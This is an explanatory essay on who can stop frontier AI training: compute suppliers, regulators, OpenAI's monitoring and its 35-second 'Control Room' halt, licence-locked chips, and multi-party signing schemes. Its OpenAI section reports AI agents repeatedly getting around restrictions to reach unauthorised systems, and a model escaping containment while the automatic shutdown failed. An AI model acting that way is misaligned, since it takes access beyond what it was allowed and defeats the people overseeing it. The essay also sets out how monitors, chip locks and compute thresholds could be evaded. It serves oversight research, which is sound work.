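Google DeepMind's leaders face a veto of a kind, since they need chips from a parent company whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can refuse them. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Pichai's veto might restrain a head of the lab who had plans of his own, but it does nothing to stop a plan that Pichai shares. Outside shareholders couldn't easily overrule him either, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half the votes in its parent, Alphabet.

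### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's October prospectus describes a plan, called Anthropic Direct, to set up its own data centres, as Google has, and depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Forlini reports that the company began signing purchase commitments and leases for the plan around the end of September 2026 and expects it to account for a growing share of its spending on compute. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. That is about $25 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic was paying for all its compute in the spring of 2026.

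"Its own data centres" is a generous description, because outside partners will find the land, secure the power, provide the buildings, run the sites and lease the compute to Anthropic. Anthropic's rivals are also still involved. Forlini lists Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs, as Anthropic's largest infrastructure partner in 2026, with $42 billion in potential financing, followed by Google with $20 billion and Amazon with $15 billion.

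Anthropic's leaders would therefore still depend on someone else's buildings and electricity, and a partner that runs a site can disconnect it. But the new partners may be less able to exercise a veto than the cloud companies. A landlord can read the power meter, but may see little else if Anthropic manages the machines and the network between them. The landlord also probably employs few people who could tell a worrying training run from an ordinary one. But if it had no model of its own, it would have no rival product to protect, so it would be easier to believe that it had refused for safety reasons. It is not public whether the leases allow a partner to suspend service over safety.

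Anthropic has good commercial and political reasons for the plan, so treating it as an attempt to escape oversight would be unfair. But each step towards ownership removes a company that could have refused.

### Who could still refuse Google

A company that supplies its own compute still needs electricity, new chips and legal permission. These dependencies differ greatly in how quickly a refusal would affect chips already installed, which are the ones that matter for a training run in progress.

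| Who refuses | When installed chips would stop | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator with authority over every cluster | Within minutes if staff obey, or days if the company goes to court | American law gives no regulator this authority |
| A legally separate compute company within the group | Within minutes | The parent company can replace its directors |
| A power company | At once, or after perhaps a day or two on backup generators | Utilities must generally serve customers who pay |
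| A chip factory | Not at all, apart from gradual ageing | The refusal affects only new chips |
| A supplier of equipment to chip factories | Not at all | The refusal affects only new chips, and everyone's |

A regulator seems to us the most promising of these. Directly inspecting labs that supply their own compute, an idea from Heim and colleagues, would close the gap that SB 1047 left. Nuclear regulation is a precedent for stopping a company that owns and runs its own plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and in March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

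Nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like and can often see when staff break a rule, but an inspector in a data centre could not tell what a model was for by looking at the machines. The inspector would need access to the lab's records and researchers as well as the building. The lab's own technicians would also have to carry out an order to stop, unless the inspector had a switch to shut the machines down.

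A legally separate compute company would put a second set of managers between the lab and the chips. BT did something similar in Britain in 2018, when it moved the staff who run its broadband network into Openreach, a subsidiary with a largely independent board, because the regulator Ofcom feared that BT was favouring its own services over those of rivals that used the network. Google could likewise put its clusters in a company that had to treat Google DeepMind and Anthropic as customers on equal terms. That company could refuse a training run as quickly as any cloud provider. But BT still owns Openreach and controls its overall budget, and an owner that disliked a refusal could change the board unless a regulator prevented it. The separation would still make an improper order more visible, because someone would have to overrule a board.

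Power companies have the simplest physical means of stopping a training run. Under Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, large new electricity users, including data centres, must be able to cut their demand when the grid is close to failing, and the grid operator can have them disconnected. The equipment needed to shut down a data centre from outside may therefore soon be common in one of the main states for new ones. But the law is meant to prevent blackouts, and it gives nobody the right to disconnect a lab because of what it is training. A utility also knows less about the work inside a data centre than any other party in the table. Some clusters are now harder to shut down by cutting grid power because they generate their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines at Colossus 1. In those cases, the gas supplier would be the one able to cut off the power.

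TSMC makes Google's TPUs, and if it refused to make more, Google could not easily find another factory of the same quality. But the chips already in Google's data centres would keep working for years, because they wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced 58.7% of them to problems with the GPUs. Even if every one of those problems had destroyed a chip, and far fewer did, a cluster without replacements would have lost about 10% of its chips in a year at that rate.

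Refusing a lab new chips would slow the growth of its models. If the compute used for frontier models kept doubling every six months, then after one year a lab with a fixed stock of chips would have a quarter of the compute it needed to keep up. It could still keep repeating its largest training run, and better algorithms would make each repetition produce a more capable model. The lab's leaders would lose very little if they already had a model good enough for their purposes.

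This gate may become stronger. Frontier labs don't now use most of the world's AI compute, so they can grow faster than total supply by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI expects the top labs may use a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many new chips the factories make. TSMC's decisions would then affect a lab's next cluster sooner, but they still wouldn't affect a training run on its existing one.

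The companies that equip the chip factories are one step further up the supply chain. If ASML stopped delivering lithography machines, TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it has for as long as it could maintain them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. Disabling them would quickly halt new production for Google, Nvidia, Apple and every other company that uses the same factory. It would be a poor way to stop one lab, and it would leave that lab with a larger share of the working chips.

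### OpenAI stops its own work

Other companies own most of OpenAI's clusters, so in principle one of them could have stopped OpenAI's training. OpenAI itself stopped it in 2026, after AI agents it was training or testing had repeatedly got around their restrictions and reached systems they had no permission to use.

After the first serious incident, in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that pause on 18 August, after it had ended. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller experiments and looked for better evidence that its safeguards worked.

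OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring. Software examines a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that if staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it covers.

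The new arrangements failed an early test on 20 September, when a model broke out of its restrictions. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and most of its other use of them with tools. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead.

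The suspension lasted until 1 October. OpenAI had said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI set this condition itself and decided when it had been met. In the same week it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said had not quite met the company's standard.

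OpenAI's August announcement does not mention the companies that host its clusters. There is no public sign that Microsoft, Oracle or any other host asked for the later suspension, carried it out or checked that OpenAI complied. A host would have struggled to notice the trouble, because OpenAI's monitors read the model's output and internal activity, which a provider normally cannot see. The model's contact with the outside world in September could have looked like a small amount of routine network traffic.

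A host could have confirmed the pause more easily. It knows which machines are working and how hard, and could have told the public that a particular cluster was idle. But OpenAI kept some smaller training and safety work going, so the host would have needed a precise list of what the company had promised to stop. As far as we know, no lab has published such a list or asked its provider to check compliance with one.

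Anthropic, by contrast, argued in August that its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. It cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but the two labs reached opposite conclusions and no outsider had the authority to question either. Labs that try to agree on a common pace also face antitrust risk. TechSpot reports that Amodei's and Altman's calls for a slower pace had helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit by late September.

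### The 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now handles a model from training to release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training to make a model behave. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Frontier training now runs without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

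The halt system is called the Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it tracks every research job in which a model generates output, including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. It stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs permission to keep running the model, and its machines store that permission for a short time, which is why stopping can take up to 35 seconds. Because the check happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, it works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop. Model output also stops if the Control Room breaks down.

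That last feature is valuable because nobody can keep a job running by disabling the switch. But the switch's scope is narrower than the phrase "stop training" suggests. Cutting off the model's output would soon stop reinforcement learning, which cannot continue for long without new attempts from the model. It would not obviously interrupt the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict existing text and does not act on anything, though OpenAI can stop such a run by other means.

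The 35 seconds also begin only once someone has decided to intervene. In September, detection and acknowledgement took about 18 minutes, and a working halt system would have ended the run soon afterwards instead of two and a half hours later. That is a large improvement when an agent is already inside another organisation's systems, but it hardly matters for preventing a model from being built, where who can give the order matters far more than how quickly it takes effect. On the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, two and a half hours is 125,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of a run of 10²⁶ operations. Even if an outsider took a day to stop the lab, less than 2% of the run would be completed in that time.

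At OpenAI, that person works for the company. An internal safety advisory group may review decisions at each stage, and a safety and security committee oversees them. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and is the closest of these to an outsider. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, it can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. That power doesn't clearly extend to training, and the events of November 2023 showed how hard it can be for a board to act against OpenAI's chief executive.

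The monitors would not necessarily help the committee either. They are meant to detect models that steal data, break into systems or evade safeguards, so a model with a hidden loyalty ordered by OpenAI's leaders might not set off an alarm. A central switch could even help such leaders, since whoever controls it can also stop the tests that might expose them. But the Control Room also gives OpenAI a single record of its research jobs, which would be very useful to an outside auditor.

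### Permission to start and power to stop

In each of OpenAI's cases, the trouble appeared after the work had begun. A regulator or provider that reviewed training runs only before they started would probably have approved these. The main model in the July incident was roughly the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule aimed at runs of unprecedented size might not have covered it. OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that its Astra models might have reached its highest category of cyber capability, and some training and evaluation of Astra was still going on when it announced the finding. Anyone asked to approve Astra beforehand would have had to rely on a forecast, most likely the lab's.

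Requiring permission to start a run still has advantages. A run that never begins leaves no partly trained model to copy or resume, and the lab has not yet spent the money. OpenAI applied this kind of control to itself when it held back its largest planned run. Refusing permission is also easier for an outsider than interrupting a run. The lab has to wait for an answer, whereas someone who can only interrupt has to notice a problem, be sure enough to act, and then face the blame for the cost.

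Permission that a lab must renew during a run would combine some of both. OpenAI moved towards this in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Because the requirement would apply to continuing a run, a reviewer could take account of what the model had done so far. The lab would still write the documents, and leaders with something to hide would leave it out. The proposal also doesn't give anyone outside the lab the power to reject them.

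OpenAI could add an outside veto with few changes to its systems. Its research jobs already need a permission that expires within seconds, and the Control Room could require a second one from an outside body before a job continued. But OpenAI's engineers maintain the software and could remove the second check, or run a job on machines that don't use it. A host could make that harder by requiring the check for every large job on its clusters. Google has no such host, so an outside permission would bind it only if its own engineers could not remove the check.

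## Chips that stop working without a fresh licence

Offline licensing builds the outside permission into the chip instead of a lab's software. The chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid signed licence. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets another. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two American research organisations, published versions of the idea in January 2024. They mainly wanted to make smuggled chips useless in China, but the same mechanism would work on a chip in California.

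### How a licence runs down

The scheme depends on a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The issuer keeps a private key and signs licences with it. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version with five steps:

1. When the chip starts up, it reads a licence from its memory. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowed amount of use.
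2. The chip checks the signature, checks that the licence is for this chip, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowed amount to a counter.
4. The counter runs down while the chip works.
5. At zero the chip stops and looks for a new licence. If it finds none, it does no further work.

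Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. That lasts nearly seven days of continuous use at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, close to the speed of an Nvidia H100. The scheme is "offline" because the chip checks the licence itself. The owner can request licences by email and carry them into a data centre with no internet connection. An expiring licence works better than a shutdown command because an owner could block the command by disconnecting the chip.

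The lock stays with the chip, so a lab that owns its building and generates its own electricity would still need a fresh licence from the issuer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that locked chips would restrain even an undeclared cluster.

A licence lock is harder to enforce against Google than against a lab that buys its chips from Nvidia. Petrie's 2024 version puts the lock in firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and relies on the chip's maker to approve only firmware that contains the lock. Google would be approving the firmware for its own TPUs, so a law would have to require a lock in the circuits themselves and let outsiders inspect the design.

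### Three places to put the lock

In RAND's version, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. Fifty thousand such chips would do the work of 500, and the 58-day training run in the earlier example would take almost 16 years. This would effectively stop the run unless it was nearly over. A run with three days of work left could still finish in about ten months.

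RAND compares its scheme to Intel On Demand, in which Intel sells processors with some features locked and unlocks them for customers who buy a licence. So a chip can enforce a licence against ordinary business customers, but a lab's leaders might have far more to gain than those customers do from breaking the lock.

Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory traffic and power, and that RAND describes how extra logic could cap these counts at a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to measure use but the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging.

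CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes adding a hardened security module to every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. Owners would therefore have to install security fixes to keep their chips running. A government could have the module built in years before deciding whether to use it.

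A single security module gives an attacker only one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would do a simple but essential job, such as routing data, and would stop doing it without authorisation. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block would generate a random number, and a licence would work only if the issuer had signed it for that number.

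The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors for each, mostly to check signatures, and the H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add the protections that bank cards and payment terminals need. Even if each block were five times as large, the blocks would take up only 2.5% of the chip in total. The engineering may be a bigger obstacle than the space. Petrie accepts that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a fault in them could stop a legitimate owner from using the chip.

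| | RAND | CNAS | Petrie's embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the lock sits | Usage counters with added logic | One security module | Thousands of blocks across the chip |
| Without a licence | 1% of performance | The module blocks the chip | Essential circuits stop |
| Main advantage | Builds on circuits that chips already have | Also forces owners to install security fixes | No single part whose failure unlocks the chip |
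| Main drawback | Weak against a determined owner | Everything depends on one module | Needs a new generation of chips |

In both of Petrie's versions, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, which makes ordinary breakdowns more troublesome. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted nearly eight times a day. If even some of those interruptions had required a chip to restart, Meta would have needed fresh licences at all hours.

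### The delay before a refusal takes effect

An issuer stops a run by declining to renew its licences, so the run continues until the current ones expire. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and a lab loads the first set on the day it starts a 58-day run. If the issuer becomes suspicious in the first week, it can stop the run on day 30, when it is about half finished. If the issuer becomes suspicious on day 31, just after renewal, the new licences last until day 60 and the lab finishes its model.

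Shorter licences reduce this delay. With seven-day licences, the lab could complete at most about 12% of the run after a refusal, and with one-day licences less than 2%. But shorter licences make the industry more dependent on the issuer. If the licensing system failed for five days, one-day licences would leave every chip idle for at least four days. A 50,000-chip cluster would lose at least 4.8 million chip-hours, about 7% of the run. An owner with 30-day licences who always renewed a week early could work through the failure, but could also keep working for up to 37 days after a refusal.

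Spare licences cause the same problem. Petrie would like chips to store several, so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt work. But if each chip had a fresh 30-day licence in use and one spare, a lab could finish an entire 58-day run after the issuer had refused to supply any more. Petrie proposes that the issuer demand attestation, a signed statement from the chip showing that it has used its earlier licences.

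An issuer could also stagger the expiry dates. If they were spread evenly over 30 days, a refusal to renew would immediately start removing about 1,700 chips a day from the cluster. The lab would still get the equivalent of 15 days' full use from the remaining chips. That equals the average delay when all the licences expire together, but it would no longer depend on when the issuer refused.

The firmware version may not allow short licences, because the chip would record each licence it has used in memory it can't erase. Petrie guesses that current chips have tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory. At one bit per licence, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life could accept a new licence only about every 18 days. His embedded design avoids this limit because its random numbers make a permanent record unnecessary, and for that design he suggests licences that last for days.

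### What exists in December 2026

Current chips have several of the necessary parts. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks its firmware before starting and blocks a return to older versions. CNAS found many of the required features on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and thought that firms could probably add the rest with moderate effort. The hard part would be securing the lock against an owner who wants to break it. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work.

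In April 2026 Ansari classed built-in usage meters and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Citing CNAS, Ansari adds about four years for the new chips to become widespread. If chip companies had started in December 2026, the chips would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also warns that the opportunity may pass, because the scheme relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips.

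*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls research on licences for AI chips "nascent". Some of the open questions it lists are basic: what the chip should measure, how much use a licence should allow, how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips, and whether existing start-up checks would withstand a hostile owner.

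A firmware lock could be ready much sooner. In April 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months, and that chip companies could install a working version on new and existing chips within a year. He thought this was probably simpler than the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because licensing doesn't require detecting what a chip is computing. Such a lock can also fail without an attack. Within weeks of launching the first gaming chip with the mining limit, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it.

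More than two years after Petrie's estimate, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a data-centre AI chip that needs a licence to run. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, the nearest work from 2026, describes a way to recognise individual chips by their physical characteristics, with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. That could help an issuer confirm which chip it was licensing, but it doesn't stop a chip from working.

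### Chips already in data centres

A lock built into new chips doesn't affect the chips that labs and cloud companies already have. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip had a lock from a certain date, unlocked chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and about 4% after four years. This fits the four years that Ansari allows for the new chips to spread.

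But unlocked chips can still be numerous even as their share shrinks. A lab that owned enough of them could keep repeating its largest training run, as it could if chipmakers refused to make new chips.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that waiting makes the problem worse. At the same rate of growth, the stock of unlocked computing power would be about 3.5 times as large after 18 months of development and 28 times as large after four years. They therefore favour methods that can be added to existing chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise predicts that much of the world's compute will remain outside any such scheme during a long transition.

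Petrie suggests that governments require owners to install the new firmware or, if governments can't do that, make installing it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Such conditions would put pressure on a lab that needs next year's chips, but very little on leaders who plan to use the chips they already have. Engineers could also enclose existing chips with a separate processor that supervises them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought one such design could be ready to install in less than two years.

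### When the owner is the opponent

Any chip lock is hardest to defend against someone who has the chip, along with time, money and skilled staff. Makers of commercial chips mostly design security features to protect customers' data. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that Nvidia does not intend the H100's security features to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A lab that owns its clusters has the physical access such attacks require, and can limit entry to the building to its own staff.

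Making tampering impossible would be expensive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a sealed enclosure around each chip that erases the chip's secret keys if anyone interferes with it, and can optionally disable the chip for good. The enclosure has to let out the large amount of heat an AI chip produces and allow technicians to replace faulty parts. O'Gara and colleagues also worry about false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in a hundred years, a cluster of 50,000 would have more than one a day.

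Tampering is easier to detect than to prevent. A tamper-evident chip or case lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply whether someone has interfered with it. CNAS recommends tamper evidence as the next step after firmware, and thinks it could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari compares this to the work of International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who can't physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material but can make it likely that others find out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a basic tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres, perhaps with seals, locks and cameras, could be ready in one to three years.

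Inspectors could check a random sample of chips, because a lab needs thousands of unlocked chips to train anything large. If a lab has unlocked 5,000 of its 50,000 chips, an inspector who examines 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one unlocked chip, provided that the seals are reliable and the lab can't steer the inspector towards untouched ones.

Tamper evidence seems better suited to an American lab than to a hostile state. A lab's leaders need employees, customers and a legal right to operate, and secretly altering thousands of chips would require help from people who might report it. Tamper evidence would deter these leaders if they feared discovery, but not if they expected the new model to put them beyond punishment. An annual inspection could also come months after a 58-day run had ended, so inspections would have to be frequent and unannounced to stop a run in progress.

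### The danger of a stolen key

Anyone who stole the private key used to sign licences could issue as many as they liked, making the lock useless. Destroying every copy of the key could do more damage, because every chip that depended on it would stop within one licence period and never work again. Hospitals, banks and armed forces increasingly depend on AI that runs on these chips. Critics of chip controls, including Nvidia, which has publicly opposed kill switches, therefore see the mechanism itself as a security threat.

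Petrie proposes storing the keys in specialised secure hardware, keeping encrypted backups in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys limits the damage from one theft but gives the issuer more keys to protect. He would also require several parties to sign each licence, so that one theft would not be enough to forge one.

CNAS replies that offline licensing doesn't have to include a remote shutdown at will, and doesn't advocate one. Licences expire on a schedule the owner knows in advance. A hacker who broke into the issuer's systems could prevent renewals but could not immediately switch off the world's AI chips, and the issuer would have until the licences expired to recover. This is a fairly good reply, but it depends on long licences, and stopping a training run requires short ones. A compromise might be short licences for the largest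 training clusters and long ones for everything else, though a lab might then try to train on the chips with long licences.

Opponents also cite the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in way for officials to read private communications. CNAS names it as an example to avoid. A licensing lock can be much less intrusive, because a chip can check a signature without revealing anything about its work. Petrie's embedded blocks must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, though, which could worry operators of isolated data centres, who would need to be sure that no other data left with the numbers.

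### Who would issue the licences

The engineering papers mostly leave this question open. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, observes that whoever holds the signing key is in effect the governing authority.

CNAS mentions the chip's manufacturer or a regulator as possible issuers of the licences. Petrie thinks the issuer should probably not be the manufacturer, which might avoid refusing licences because of the bad publicity. A manufacturer could also use the power commercially. It could charge for continued use after selling the chip or, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, enforce its terms of service against customers who used cheap gaming chips in data centres. CNAS and Petrie both hope chip companies will accept the lock in return for permission to export more. That would reward Nvidia for locking chips it sells abroad, but would give it no reason to lock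 those it sells to American labs.

If chips stopped working without a fresh licence, the government agency issuing the licences would have far more power over labs than it has now. Anthropic's suppliers kept serving it during the 34 days before a court blocked Hegseth's ban. If Anthropic's chips had needed 30-day licences from the same government, the government could have let every licence expire by then without any supplier's cooperation. A court could order the agency to resume issuing licences, but the lab would already have lost the use of its machines. The agency would have the same power over any country that bought American chips, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable.

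An issuer would also know little about what it was licensing, because each licence names a chip and an amount of use, not a training run. Petrie suggests that applications could ask about purpose and location, and that owners could automate most of the renewal process. Routine renewal might catch a stolen chip but, like an identity check, would not catch misuse by a lab's own leaders. The issuer would need evidence from cloud companies' readings, inspectors or whistleblowers to justify a refusal. If it refused licences only for the suspected cluster, the lab could move the run to other licensed chips. Refusing them for all the lab's chips would also cut off the lab's customers. Petrie hopes that later versions could license particular models or jobs.

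If officials do nothing, a chip that needs a fresh licence also stops working, whereas most laws let a company carry on until someone acts against it. This would help the agency if a lab tried to delay it in court. But every lab would depend on the agency staying open to renew its licences, and the federal government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days. A second issuer that could renew licences would protect against that, but a lab refused by the first issuer could then try to persuade the second.

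## Training runs that need several signatures

A lab could not play two licence issuers off against each other if its chips needed signatures from both. Sastry and colleagues extend this idea to several parties, who would share a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. Chips would begin the work only after all of them had signed for it. In one country, the parties might be a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. This comes closer than any other proposal to a veto that neither a lab's leaders nor any single official controls. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios may justify it.

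Each party would have its own signing key. A lab planning a run would send every party the same description of it. Each party would sign the description only if it approved of the run, and the chips would start once they had enough valid signatures.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sastry and colleagues offer the permissive action link as a precedent. This lock keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. They describe it as requiring several authorised people, which reduces the risk from a mistake or from one malicious officer.

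President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, when allied troops had access to some of them. The locks restrain people below the president, who can still order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. An exact counterpart at a lab would stop a rogue engineer from starting a training run but allow any run the chief executive had authorised. Shared signatures would have to bind the chief executive too, which is harder.

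The timing also differs. A president makes a single decision to use a weapon, perhaps within minutes, and can't take it back. A training run lasts for weeks, so signers could review it while it runs and withdraw their consent. But a lab can copy a finished model to chips without a lock, whereas a weapon is destroyed when it is used. Wrong refusals also do more harm in training, because labs train models all the time, while a warhead stays locked for nearly all its life with no loss to anyone.

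### How many signatures to require

A k-of-n scheme requires signatures from any k of its n signers. Suppose three signers judge each run independently, and each wrongly refuses a sound run 10% of the time and wrongly approves a dangerous one 30% of the time. If all three must sign, the scheme blocks about 27% of sound runs (1 − 0.9³) and passes about 3% of dangerous ones (0.3³). If any two signatures are enough, it blocks about 3% of sound runs but passes about 22% of dangerous ones.

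| | One signer | Any two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a sound run | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| Passes a dangerous run | 30% | 22% | 3% |
| Passes a dangerous run if the lab controls one signer | 100% | 51% | 9% |
| Passes a dangerous run if one ruler decides for every signer | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Requiring all three signatures gives much better protection against a lab that has bribed or befriended one signer. It adds nothing if one ruler controls all three signers, because the signatures then reflect a single judgement. The 30% figure holds only if that ruler judges honestly, and a ruler colluding with the lab would approve every run. Three federal agencies may be closer to one signer than to three if the president can dismiss their heads.

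Cryptography can't show whose orders a signer was following, even when the signature is valid. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes signed records for AI agents that have halted. Its scheme can require signatures from k of n registered people and counts each person once, but this only stops one person from signing twice.

Honest signers can also make the same mistake if they all rely on the same documents. Suppose the lab's paperwork misleads all three signers in 20% of dangerous runs, and each signer independently misjudges 12.5% of the rest. Each signer then wrongly approves 30% of dangerous runs, and all three approve about 20%, compared with 3% if their errors were fully independent. Signers therefore need separate sources of information as well as separate employers.

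Repeated approval makes wrong refusals more likely. If signers had to approve a 58-day run again every week, it would go through nine rounds. At the error rates above, and if each week's judgements were independent, a sound run would have a 94% chance of at least one interruption if all three had to sign, and a 23% chance if two were enough. Real signers would be more consistent from week to week, and an interruption might delay the run by only a few days, but a lab would still have good reason to prefer the two-signature rule.

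### A processor that supervises the chip

A signature has to refer to something the chips can check. If it covered the exact program and data, engineers would need new signatures whenever they fixed a bug or changed a setting mid-run, but the lab could change everything except the size of the run if the signature covered only that.

The most detailed attempt at this problem is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set it out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, for the British research agency ARIA. Their design puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. A sealed enclosure protects both the chip and the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, and block work that breaks a rule.

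It would also track a training run across thousands of chips. Whenever a chip produced an intermediate result, its guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt recording how many operations had gone into it. The next chip would add its own operations to the total. The final receipts would show how much compute had produced the model, so a rule could apply to a whole training run and not just to a single chip. For example, the processors could block training past 10²⁶ operations unless the required parties had signed. They could also require safety tests at intervals and stop training if the model became too capable.

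The owner would have to install new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working. These updates would let the rules change as AI changes. The design does not specify who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. It also allows operating licences, which could cover all use of a chip or one named training run. A licence might need signatures from any one of several governments, a majority of them, or all of them.

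Two of the optional features could directly constrain a lab's leaders. One is a binding commitment, in which an owner puts its own chips under a rule that it can't remove for a fixed period. A lab could commit its clusters for a year to a rule that large runs need outside signatures, and others could verify the commitment. A chief executive who later regretted this could not undo it by making a deal with a supplier, as he could with a contract. The other encrypts a model's weights so that only approved FlexHEG chips can run the model. That would address much of the problem of copies, as long as nobody broke an enclosure.

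Petrie and three colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but they expect high physical security to take several years. They also gave up part of Dalrymple's original idea. He wanted chips that would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, report to nobody, and block future rules that took away the owner's privacy. They concluded that early versions could not do this, because many dangers depend on what someone does with a result after it leaves the chip, and nobody yet knows how to write a precise rule against abusive future rules.

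A lab could also get around the receipts by training several smaller models separately, each below the threshold, and combining them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable part. Petrie and colleagues think this would limit the system's capabilities, and that regulators could lower the thresholds to allow for it. Their proposal would also exempt small clusters with slow outside connections. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better distributed training methods might let someone build a dangerous model across many such clusters, each of them legal. It suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing their permitted size, though a smaller size limit would require more intrusive tracking of chips.

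### Buterin's weekly signature

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a simpler design in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would let people cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years, to give them time to prepare for a dangerous AI. Buterin would rather make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, but he would want this option if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

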